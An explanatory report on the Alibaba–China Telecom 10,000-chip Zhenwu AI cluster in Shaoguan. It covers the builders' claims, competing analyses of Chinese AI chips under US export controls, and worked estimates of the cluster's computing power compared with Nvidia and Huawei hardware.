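# The 10,000-chip Zhenwu AI cluster of Alibaba and China Telecom in Shaoguan

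## What Alibaba and China Telecom launched in Shaoguan

The Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster consists of 10,000 interconnected AI chips in a China Telecom data centre in Shaoguan, a city in northern Guangdong province in southern China. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, developed the Zhenwu chips. Its cloud unit, Alibaba Cloud, announced the cluster on Tuesday 7 April 2026 and described it as "fully domestic", Quartz reported. Alibaba and China Telecom expect the cluster to grow to 100,000 chips. It was apparently running before the announcement, since 勃潺, writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reported that it went online on 3 April.

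T-Head (Pingtouge in Chinese), Alibaba's chip design subsidiary, develops the Zhenwu chips. Like most chip designers, it leaves manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Alibaba Cloud supplies the system around the chips, including the software that customers use to rent machines, train their own models or use ready-made ones. China Telecom, one of China's large state-owned telephone and internet operators, owns and operates the facility, according to w.media's *Alibaba launches AI data center in China using domestically developed chips* (2026). It also rents out the capacity through its online platform.

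### AI chips, models and clusters

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, the computer multiplies the input by these parameters in layer after layer, and an AI chip can do thousands of these multiplications at once. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. T-Head calls its own chips parallel processing units (PPUs), and the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei sells neural processing units (NPUs) under the name Ascend. Chinese reports count all of these as "cards", after the circuit boards that carry them, so a "10,000-card cluster" has 10,000 AI chips.

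A language model needs chips for both training and inference. In training, the model predicts the next token, or short piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In inference, the finished model answers users' requests with its parameters fixed. Training a large model is one long job that occupies many chips together, while inference consists of many small jobs that each need only a few chips.

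Memory is one reason why a single chip is not enough. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. AI chips keep the parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. The Zhenwu 810E, which T-Head launched in January 2026, has 96 gigabytes of HBM, TechNode reported, so the model would need three chips to hold the parameters alone. Training takes far more memory because the software also stores a correction and several running averages for every parameter. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure, the same model fills 1.6 terabytes, or the memory of 17 chips.

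Time is the larger constraint. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip sustaining 100 trillion operations a second would need about 1,900 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about 70 days if they lost no time coordinating their work.

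That proviso is hard to meet because groups of chips usually work on different portions of the text and must pool their corrections after each step before any of them can go on. One slow connection or broken chip can hold up all the rest. A cluster therefore includes the network that joins the chips and the software that divides the work, as well as the chips themselves. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the Chinese chip company Moore Threads, compared 256 chips to an orchestra of 256 good musicians, for whom the difficulty is playing together. He also said that training and inference jobs now often span hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of chips (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*).

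Chinese engineers had faced these difficulties well before the Shaoguan launch. The journal article *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* describes a cluster of 18,432 domestic NPUs and lists a low share of usable computing power, immature domestic technology, network bottlenecks and complicated maintenance as problems of such clusters. After engineers tuned its hardware and software together, the cluster could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They also halved the time a training job took to resume from its last saved state after an interruption.

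The usual measure of a cluster's computing power is the petaflops, a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, which Chinese reports shorten to "P". The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equates 10,000 petaflops with five million high-performance notebook computers. A petaflops figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Huawei showed a machine of 1,024 chips that provides 1,000 petaflops with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and 2,000 with 4-bit numbers (FP4), as 杨 reported. Two clusters are therefore comparable only at the same precision, which many announcements leave out. The launch coverage of the Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster in Quartz, w.media and Huanqiu gives the number of chips but no petaflops figure.

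### The builders' claims

The claims about the cluster come from its builders, but they are available through press reports rather than an original statement from Alibaba Cloud or China Telecom. The *South China Morning Post* and the American broadcaster CNBC covered the announcement, and much of the other English coverage draws on one or both. NDTV's *China Steps Up AI Race As Alibaba Unveils 10,000-Card Computing Cluster*, for example, summarizes the *Post*'s article. Agreement among these outlets therefore doesn't independently confirm the claims. 勃潺 gives the fullest account, and is the only one to include the comparison behind each performance figure.

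| Subject | The builders' claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Operation as one system | 10,000 chips work together like a single supercomputer | 勃潺, NDTV, w.media |
| Size of models | Training and inference for models with hundreds of billions of parameters | 勃潺, Quartz |
| Latency | As low as 4 microseconds from end to end | 勃潺, NDTV, w.media |
| Use of the network | Above 95% at peak | 勃潺 |
| Efficiency | Over 30% higher in training and inference than with "general solutions" | 勃潺; without the comparison, NDTV and w.media |
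| Throughput per chip | A 9.3-fold improvement on "traditional deployment" | 勃潺; as "nearly 10 times", w.media |
| Output per server | A nearly tenfold improvement in tokens per second | 勃潺 |
| Capacity of one server | Room for the full versions of large open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 勃潺 |
| Software | Customers can move existing programs to the cluster without rewriting them | 勃潺 |
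| Origin | "Fully domestic" | Quartz |

Latency is the time a message takes to cross the network from one chip to another, and a microsecond is a millionth of a second. Throughput is the amount of work a chip completes in a given time, usually measured in tokens per second for a language model. Efficiency has no fixed meaning, and the launch coverage does not define it.

勃潺 described the whole chain as independently developed, from the chips through the cloud platform to the applications. w.media went further and wrote of "domestically manufactured chips", which means that the chips were made as well as designed in China.

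Alibaba Cloud presented the cluster as a sign that Chinese computing was moving from performance records to "large-scale industrial implementation". McNamee's *Alibaba and China Telecom launch 10,000-chip AI data centre using own chips* repeats that line from the *Post* and adds Alibaba's reason for expanding to 100,000 chips, which is to lower costs further and use computing resources more efficiently.

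Reports differ on what would expand. 勃潺 and McNamee wrote that the cluster would, while Quartz referred to the facility and w.media to the site. The difference matters because a 100,000-card cluster in the strict sense connects all 100,000 chips at high speed, as Wang and Ma (2026) explain in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*. A site could hold as many chips in ten separate clusters, but no single job could then use them all as one machine.

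### What was "first" about it

Alibaba Cloud says Shaoguan has the first Zhenwu cluster of this size in the Greater Bay Area, the Chinese government's name for Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities of Guangdong around the Pearl River Delta. Alibaba Cloud already had clusters this large elsewhere. According to TechNode, when T-Head launched the 810E in January 2026, the chip was running in several 10,000-card clusters on Alibaba Cloud and served more than 400 customers. The Shaoguan cluster is in a data centre that belongs to another company.

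McNamee called the cluster the first project of this scale in the Greater Bay Area, which is wrong unless it refers only to Zhenwu clusters. Shenzhen, which lies inside the area, had switched on a 10,000-card cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in late March, w.media noted. 勃潺 reported that the Shaoguan cluster is also the first in the Greater Bay Area to come out of a national programme for very large AI computing clusters.

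Other Chinese clusters have also been described as firsts. The 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre for industrial security, presented the Shenzhen installation as the country's first fully self-reliant domestic cluster of 10,000 cards. Yet two years earlier 天翼云 (2024), China Telecom's cloud arm, had opened a domestic 10,000-card cluster in Shanghai, which it called the country's first domestic cluster with 10,000 liquid-cooled cards in a single pool to enter formal operation. Both claims depend on qualifiers such as "fully self-reliant" and "liquid-cooled", and neither is about the Shaoguan cluster.

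The Shaoguan site is just north of the Greater Bay Area, according to Macao News' *China Telecom and Alibaba launch major AI data centre in Guangdong* (2026). The "Greater Bay Area" label comes from the planning of China's national computing network, which has a hub for the area and puts that hub's data centres in Shaoguan. A draft policy from the neighbouring provincial capital, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, refers to the hub's "Shaoguan cluster" and aims for a delay of at most three milliseconds between Guangzhou's computing centres and Shaoguan. "Cluster" here means the city's whole group of data centres, as it does in the headline of 东方财富网's *AI的风吹向粤北 大湾区唯一集群如何“织网”* (2026), which calls Shaoguan the area's only cluster.

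China Telecom has a second installation in Shaoguan that is easy to mistake for the Zhenwu cluster. On 9 July 2026 the city launched a cluster of 11,520 Huawei Ascend chips with a total of 9,000 petaflops, according to 中国新闻网's *大湾区首个昇腾万卡智算集群在广东韶关上线* (2026). 东方财富网's *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群落户韶关* (2026) reports that the general manager of China Telecom and a Huawei executive director attended the ceremony. The publicity closely resembles that of April. A China Telecom manager called the Ascend cluster entirely Chinese in development and production, according to IT之家's *开启“算力自主”，粤港澳大湾区国产智算超万卡集群发布* (2026), and its promoters also claimed a first for the Greater Bay Area. Their slogan, "domestic chips train domestic models" (国芯训国模), helps distinguish it from the Zhenwu cluster.

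The figure of 9,000 petaflops is for the Huawei machines, not the Zhenwu chips. *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群韶关上线* (唐, 2026) specifies that it applies to 16-bit numbers (FP16). *韶关上架智能算力达5.1万P，建成6个万卡集群* (吴, 2026) reported that Shaoguan had six 10,000-card clusters by late October, so "the 10,000-card cluster in Shaoguan" does not identify the Alibaba system unless the chip is also named.

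## Three readings of the cluster

Commentators have reached three main conclusions about Alibaba's chips and the clusters that use them. Alibaba Cloud presents the Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster as a sign that China's AI computing has matured. Sceptical analysts think that Chinese AI chips depend on foreign suppliers and are too weak and too scarce for large clusters to compensate. Other writers think the chip matters less than its owner, because Alibaba also has a cloud business and its own AI models.

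Only Alibaba Cloud's statement and the launch coverage are about Shaoguan. The sceptics wrote mostly about Huawei. The writers who stress integration discussed Alibaba's chips in general, and most wrote before the cluster opened.

### Industrial maturity

A chip is mature by Alibaba Cloud's standard of "large-scale industrial implementation" when ordinary businesses can use it for routine work, whether or not it sets records. According to NDTV, Alibaba said the healthcare and advanced manufacturing industries were already using the cluster. The article also cites unnamed analysts who saw the Shaoguan and Shenzhen clusters as part of a shift from "hardware substitution" to "software collaboration". In other words, once Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones, the remaining work is to make software run well on them.

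This optimism rests on a technical argument that many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones. w.media applied it to Shaoguan, writing that Chinese companies build larger clusters and improve the network instead of matching the best foreign chips one by one. The graphics-chip analyst Jon Peddie gave a fuller version in *Alibaba builds its own AI stack* in September 2026, when T-Head announced the Zhenwu V900. He argued that Alibaba needs enough computing power, memory, connection speed and software support for thousands of chips to work together efficiently, not a chip that equals Nvidia's latest in every specification. He also thought that the hundreds of thousands of Zhenwu chips already delivered mattered more than any comparison of peak performance.

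A cluster's useful output is the number of chips multiplied by the computing power of each and by utilisation, the share of that power a real job achieves. Suppose a foreign chip is five times as powerful as a domestic one. At equal utilisation, 10,000 domestic chips do the work of 2,000 foreign ones. If the domestic cluster loses more time to communication and reaches only 30% utilisation while the foreign one reaches 40%, it needs about 13,300 chips to do the same work. The builder must then find nearly seven times as many chips as the foreign cluster uses, with the space and electricity to run them.

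Huawei has had some success with this approach. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips with high-speed connections, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips. The research group Epoch AI, which is otherwise doubtful about Huawei's prospects, thinks such systems are arguably where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia.

Peddie cautioned that Alibaba has not published enough standard test results to compare the V900 directly with Nvidia's current chips. He also cautioned that scale can compensate for weaker chips only if a company can get enough of them, which depends on manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit.

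### A modest and dependent system

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China cannot obtain enough AI chips. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), which he wrote to defend US export controls, compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published chip plans. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. If both companies kept to their plans, they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

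McGuire then multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. He was deliberately generous to Huawei, assuming it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output of computing power would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia was both improving its chips and making more of them. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's.

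Epoch AI reached a similar result in 2026, when it estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. On paper, each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also put Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, the number McGuire had used as an aggressive assumption. Huawei had apparently made far more chips than most public estimates allowed, but its share of computing power was still very small.

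Both analyses trace the shortage to manufacturing. US and allied controls keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, which limits the power and number of chips its foundries can make. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the tightest constraint in 2026, and estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found processors from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

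These figures describe Huawei rather than T-Head. Epoch AI calls Huawei a useful proxy for China because it is the country's leading designer of AI chips. The proxy is reasonable for limits that all Chinese designers share, such as the state of the country's foundries. It is less reliable for memory, because one company may have bought or stockpiled more foreign memory than another.

When T-Head launched the Zhenwu M890 in May 2026, Myron Xie of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Zhenwu was gaining ground with Chinese businesses but still trailed leading Western chips in computing power, memory and bandwidth, according to *Alibaba Unveils AI Chip in Bid to Counter Nvidia*. Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research said the M890 might not match the raw power of Nvidia's H200 but was a "believable replacement" within China. The Shaoguan cluster opened a month before that launch, so its chips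 are probably the older 810E. Observers usually compare the 810E with two chips that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, the H20 and the A800, which is based on a 2020 design.

The cluster is also small compared with the largest American sites. McGuire put the biggest data centre operating in late 2025, the Colossus site of Elon Musk's xAI, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200 chips. That is more than 27 times the number of chips in Shaoguan, and each H200 is more powerful than a Zhenwu chip. The cluster also accounts for less than 2% of the more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips that T-Head had shipped by May 2026.

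McGuire and Epoch AI compare countries' capacity to develop and run the most advanced models, but clusters have other uses. A hospital or factory that rents a few dozen chips to run an existing model is little affected by Nvidia's total output. For such work, the price of moving data from memory can matter more than the price of arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but roughly the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The calculation assumes a price for the Huawei chip, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's better software to widen the gap in practice. Still, a chip that is far behind the best can be a sensible purchase for running finished models.

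### Integration matters more than the chip

The newsletter Geopolitechs and the Chinese business publication Caixin both made this argument soon after T-Head launched the 810E in January 2026. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack* describes a "golden triangle" of T-Head's chips, Alibaba Cloud and Tongyi Lab, which develops the Qwen models. It argues that only Google and Alibaba have strong businesses in all three areas. Caixin's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) concludes that stable uses for a chip matter more than its technical specifications.

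Guaranteed demand helps a chip designer because new chips are hard to sell. Customers hesitate to adopt a chip until others have tested it and written software for it, and the designer can't improve it much without seeing it in use. Alibaba can get around this by being its own first customer. Its shopping recommendations and automated customer service already need large amounts of computing, as Caixin points out, and Alibaba Cloud used earlier T-Head chips before Zhenwu. Caixin questions whether independent Chinese designers such as Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren can sustain their growth without such steady demand.

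Owning all three layers also lets engineers adapt each to the others, for example by changing a model to suit the chip's memory or designing the next chip around the operations the model uses most. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made this case to investors on 19 March 2026, in remarks translated in Momentum Asia's *Alibaba Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He conceded that Chinese chips lag behind foreign ones in manufacturing process and performance, but said that designing chips, cloud systems and Qwen models together gave Alibaba better performance for the money than companies that only sell chips. He considered supply even more important because he expected computing power to remain scarce for three to five years.

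Alibaba (2026) called this integration a "structural competitive advantage" on the same day, and cited the investment bank Morgan Stanley and its own chairman, Joe Tsai, in support. The company has an interest in the claim, and Wu overstated it when he described Alibaba as the only Chinese cloud provider that designs chips. Huawei and Baidu also have their own chips and tie them closely to their software and cloud services, as Caixin notes. Both also develop large language models, so they have all three layers, though Alibaba may combine them better.

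### The comparison with Google

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the main precedent for this argument. Google designs the TPU, uses it in its own services, trains and runs its Gemini models on it, and rents it to cloud customers. Geopolitechs describes a cycle in which TPUs make Gemini cheaper to train and run, while Gemini's success advertises TPUs to outside customers. It credits this integration with much of Google's recovery between 2023 and 2025. It argues that Amazon and Microsoft have less control because they rely more on partners for their models, particularly Anthropic and OpenAI.

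Geopolitechs expects something similar for Zhenwu. Customers would first rent the chips through Alibaba Cloud, and some would later buy their own. As Qwen improved and relied more on Zhenwu, the chips would become more attractive, and higher volumes would lower the cost per token.

One weakness of the comparison is training. 王汉星's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference. In January, Geopolitechs reported that Alibaba already used Zhenwu in both training and running Qwen, but acknowledged that little public information was available about the chip's use in training. Alibaba has since moved closer to Google's position. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu said in November 2026 that the company was training its next Qwen model on its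 own chips, and expected them to support training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027.

Supply is a more serious difference. TSMC can make TPUs with its most advanced processes, but US export controls bar Chinese companies from using foreign foundries for advanced AI chips. Alibaba has a guaranteed use for Zhenwu chips, but that doesn't help it get them made. In November, Alibaba reported that its AI cloud revenue had grown 53% in a year, yet Wu forecast growth of only 30% to 45% for the next financial year and said that the company might reduce its long-term target for data centre capacity. The newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips rather than customers. US rules restrict the foreign chips that Alibaba can use, and T-Head will not begin mass production of the V900 until early 2027.

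Because chips are scarce, Alibaba also competes with its customers for them. *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主* (陈, 2026) reports Wu as saying that Alibaba's best chips will go first to training its own models and then to important partners. This supports the claim that Zhenwu has assured workloads. However, it could slow the part of the cycle in which outside customers, who were already using more than 60% of T-Head's chips in March, adopt the chip.

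It is also hard to know how much of Google's success came from integration. By Geopolitechs' own account, Gemini was still catching up with GPT in January 2026, and OpenAI had trained GPT on other companies' chips. Google's researchers, data and money could explain much of its recovery, and a Chinese company wouldn't acquire those by copying Google's structure.

The argument applies less well to Shaoguan than to Alibaba as a whole. China Telecom rents out the capacity there, so Alibaba's shopping and Qwen workloads may not keep those 10,000 chips in use. The cluster is a better test of demand for the chips from outside Alibaba.

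### Where the readings differ on the facts

The three readings are partly compatible. A cluster can be small by American standards, depend on foreign parts and still be a sound commercial product, especially if its chip designer also has a cloud and models. The disagreements that evidence could settle come down to six questions:

- How much computing do 10,000 Zhenwu chips provide, compared with Nvidia's chips at the same precision?
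- Can a single job use all 10,000 chips efficiently enough for their number to make up for their individual weakness?
- Which parts of the chips and the wider system come from foreign manufacturers?
- Can the builders obtain the chips and electricity to expand to 100,000 chips?
- Who uses the cluster, and do they pay enough to sustain it without Alibaba's own workloads or public money?
- How far have US export controls limited the number and quality of chips that Alibaba can deploy?

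## How much computing 10,000 Zhenwu chips provide

At 16-bit precision, the Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster has a peak of roughly 1.2 to 3.1 exaflops (an exaflops is 1,000 petaflops), and the lower half of that range is more likely. The range is wide because T-Head has not published the chip's arithmetic speed, so the estimate relies on an earlier contract, a later chip and comparisons with Nvidia's products.

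### The Zhenwu 810E

In the announcement as Quartz (2026) reported it, Alibaba Cloud called the chips Zhenwu without naming a model. They are very probably 810Es, because T-Head had launched no other Zhenwu model when the cluster opened in April 2026. T-Head launched the 810E's successor, the M890, on 20 May (Chen, *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*).

Mujtaba, in *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA's Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*, gives about 560,000 as T-Head's total shipments of all Zhenwu chips. Peddie, in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, says 560,000 M890s had shipped by that chip's launch, in which case some could have been in Shaoguan in April. Mujtaba's account is far more plausible, because the M890 had only just come out.

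T-Head's product roadmap, which Mujtaba reproduces, dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024, well before the chip reached Shaoguan. It first drew wide attention in September 2025, when the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a data centre that the telecoms operator China Unicom was building in Xining, in western China. The footage showed a table comparing an unnamed T-Head PPU and other Chinese chips with Nvidia's, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025). T-Head put the 810E on its website on 29 January 2026, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jan. 30)* (2026) identified it as the chip in the broadcast.

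Chen (2026) reported in *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* that T-Head's website lists the chip with 96 gigabytes of HBM2e, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and a chip-to-chip connection of up to 700 gigabytes a second. The connection uses T-Head's own technology, ICN, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils New AI Chip Said to Match NVIDIA H20* (2026). Caixin also reports that the chip has a PCIe 5.0 interface, the standard link between an AI chip and the rest of its server.

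BestHub's *Alibaba’s PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800*, a summary of Chinese reports on the broadcast, lists the PPU's power consumption as 400 watts. It lists the H20's as 550 watts, but the usual rating is 400, so both figures may be unreliable.

T-Head has not published the chip's peak arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth, which is how fast the processor can read from memory. These largely determine how fast a chip trains and runs models. Alibaba Cloud's *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, a programming guide for the 810E, includes a test that reached 39.75 trillion operations a second with 8-bit integers. The test is an unmodified Nvidia sample program, and Alibaba Cloud recommends its own tuned version of a matrix library for faster work, so this result isn't the chip's peak.

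Similarly, Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its Ascend 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on measuring usable computing power. The paper uses outside estimates instead.

### Comparison with Nvidia and Huawei chips

The table compares the 810E with its most common points of comparison. The Nvidia figures are the commonly published specifications. The arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which puts a system of 384 chips at 300 petaflops. The other Huawei figures come from EvoKernel's *昇腾 910C*, which lists a slightly higher speed of 800 trillion operations per second.

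| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | Not published | 96 GB | Not published | 700 GB/s |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 781 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s |

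All the arithmetic speeds are for dense calculations, in which the chip processes every number. Chipmakers often also advertise a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because the chip skips half the numbers in a fixed pattern. For example, the American chipmaker AMD lists its MI300X at 1,307 trillion operations a second dense and 2,615 trillion sparse, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. Ordinary training uses dense arithmetic, so a comparison that mixes the two speeds can be wrong by a factor of two.

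### What "comparable to the H20" means

Reports usually describe the 810E as better than the A800 and comparable to the H20. Chen states this without a source, while TechNode attributes the H20 comparison to unnamed industry insiders. TrendForce says the comparison is based on "key specifications".

The description contradicts itself if it refers to arithmetic speed, because the A800 is more than twice as fast as the H20, and a chip that beats the A800 can't also be comparable to the H20. The description fits memory capacity and link speed, which are also the figures T-Head has published. The 810E has more memory than the A800 and the same amount as the H20, and its link is faster than the A800's and somewhat slower than the H20's. The comparison is therefore probably about memory and links, and is weak evidence of how fast the chip calculates.

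By contrast, TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) calls Baidu's chip comparable to the A100 and gives its speed as 345 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Readers can check that claim against the A100's 312 trillion.

The H20 is a particularly confusing benchmark because Nvidia designed it around US export rules, which limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth when the chip came out. It has less than half the A100's arithmetic speed and about twice its memory bandwidth, so it is weak for training but strong for much of inference.

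In training, a chip processes many tokens together, so it can use each parameter many times after reading it from memory, and arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. When a finished model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for every token. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes. An H20 needs 16 milliseconds to read that much, which limits one user to about 62 tokens a second. An A100 has faster arithmetic but needs 31 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 32 tokens a second.

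The A100 catches up with the H20 as more people use the model at once, because a chip can then apply each parameter to several users' requests before reading the next one. At 16-bit precision, each additional user adds about one operation per byte read. The H20 can do 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the A100 about 153. Arithmetic therefore limits the H20's speed beyond about 37 simultaneous users. It also limits the H20 when a model processes a long prompt, since the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together.

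The 810E probably doesn't match the H20's main strength, memory bandwidth. HBM2e usually comes in stacks of up to 16 gigabytes, so the 810E's 96 gigabytes would take six. The A100 gets about 0.4 terabytes a second from each of its five HBM2e stacks. At the same speed, six stacks would give the 810E about 2.4 terabytes a second, or 60% of the H20's bandwidth. The fastest HBM2e would give it about 2.8 terabytes a second. In the example above, the 810E would produce roughly 38 tokens a second for one user, much closer to the A100 than to the H20.

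### The cluster's total computing power

The most direct evidence of the 810E's speed comes from the Xining data centre. TrendForce reported that Alibaba Cloud signed a contract there for 1,024 servers with 16,384 T-Head chips, totalling 1,945 petaflops. That is about 119 trillion operations a second per chip, or 80% of the H20's speed.

The contract figures are consistent with other accounts of the broadcast. The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*, which carries a Reuters report, gives a total of 3,579 petaflops from nearly 23,000 chips, about 72% of them from T-Head. The individual contracts in BestHub's summary add up to the same total, although the summary prints it as 3,479. T-Head's chips account for only 54% of the computing power, so their average rating was lower than that of the other chips.

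The reports don't give the precision, but one of the other contracts suggests it is 16-bit. That contract covers 4,096 chips from the Chinese designer MetaX with a total of 984 petaflops, or 240 trillion operations a second each, which matches the usual 16-bit rating of a version of MetaX's C500. If the data centre rated every supplier's chips in the same way, T-Head's 119 trillion is also a 16-bit figure.

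An estimate based on the newer M890 puts the 810E's speed somewhat higher. T-Head says the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E, and Mujtaba and Peddie both put the M890 at 0.6 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, so the 810E would reach 200 trillion operations a second. However, "performance" may refer to the speed of some real task rather than peak arithmetic. The 0.6 petaflops may also be a sparse figure. Mujtaba calls it comparable to the A100, which is true of that chip's sparse speed of 624 trillion but not of its dense speed. If the figure is sparse, the M890's dense speed would be 300 trillion and the 810E's about 100 trillion, close to the Xining figure.

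The evidence for a much faster chip is reports that an upgraded Zhenwu can outperform the A100. TechNode attributes this claim to industry insiders and applies it only to "some upgraded versions". The ordinary 810E already has more memory and a faster link than the A100, so it wouldn't need an upgrade to beat the A100 on those features. The claim is probably about arithmetic speed, which would mean the ordinary chip is slower than the A100 at arithmetic. The A100's speed is still a reasonable upper limit, because some of the chips in Shaoguan could be upgraded ones.

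| Basis of the estimate | One chip (trillion operations a second) | 10,000 chips (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Xining contract | 119 | 1.2 |
| Same arithmetic speed as the H20 | 148 | 1.5 |
| One-third of the M890 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Same arithmetic speed as the A100 | 312 | 3.1 |

These totals assume that all 10,000 chips are identical and that the 16-bit figures are for dense computation. They are also peak figures, which no real job reaches.

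The Shaoguan Ascend cluster, which China Telecom opened three months later, has only 15% more chips than the Zhenwu cluster but about three to eight times the computing power. Its stated 9,000 petaflops from 11,520 chips comes to 781 trillion operations a second per chip, the same speed that Patel and colleagues' figures imply for the Ascend 910C.

### Training and running a large model

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token counts only a model's active parameters:

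computing = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are those that the model uses for any one token. Many recent models are divided into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them, so only a small fraction of their parameters are active. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so its training took about 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or 4.75 × 10²⁴, operations.

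At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips would perform about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second and finish the training in 93 days if the 810E matches the H20's arithmetic speed. At the same utilisation, they would take 44 days if it matches the A100's speed and 116 days at the Xining speed.

Neither Alibaba nor China Telecom has published a utilisation figure for a training job in Shaoguan. At 30% utilisation, each of these times would be a third longer. The formula leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

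Even so, the builders' claim that the cluster can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters is plausible. At 16 bytes per parameter, the data that the training software stores for Qwen3's parameters would fit in the memory of about 40 chips. Training such a model would take two to four months, which is practical for a company with a single large project but slow for a developer that wants to test many designs. The Shaoguan Ascend cluster could do the same job in about 15 days at the same utilisation. A training run that needed a hundred times as much computing would take the Zhenwu cluster at least 12 years.

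The cluster is better suited to running finished models. Its chips have 960 terabytes of memory in total. If its servers hold 16 chips each, as those in Xining do, each server has about 1.5 terabytes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needs about 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so the cluster could hold 625 copies, one on each server.

Those copies would have little memory left for users' conversations. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* warn that a single 810E server running the 16-bit model may handle fewer requests at once as a result. They recommend a version that uses 8-bit numbers, which halves the memory the parameters need.

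### The largest AI sites

The biggest AI data centres are far larger. McGuire estimated that the xAI site had the equivalent of 275,000 H200 chips in late 2025. Each H200 provides about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, which implies a peak of about 270 exaflops for the site, roughly 90 to 230 times the estimate for the Shaoguan Zhenwu cluster. McGuire's estimate is a year old, and the largest sites have probably grown since.

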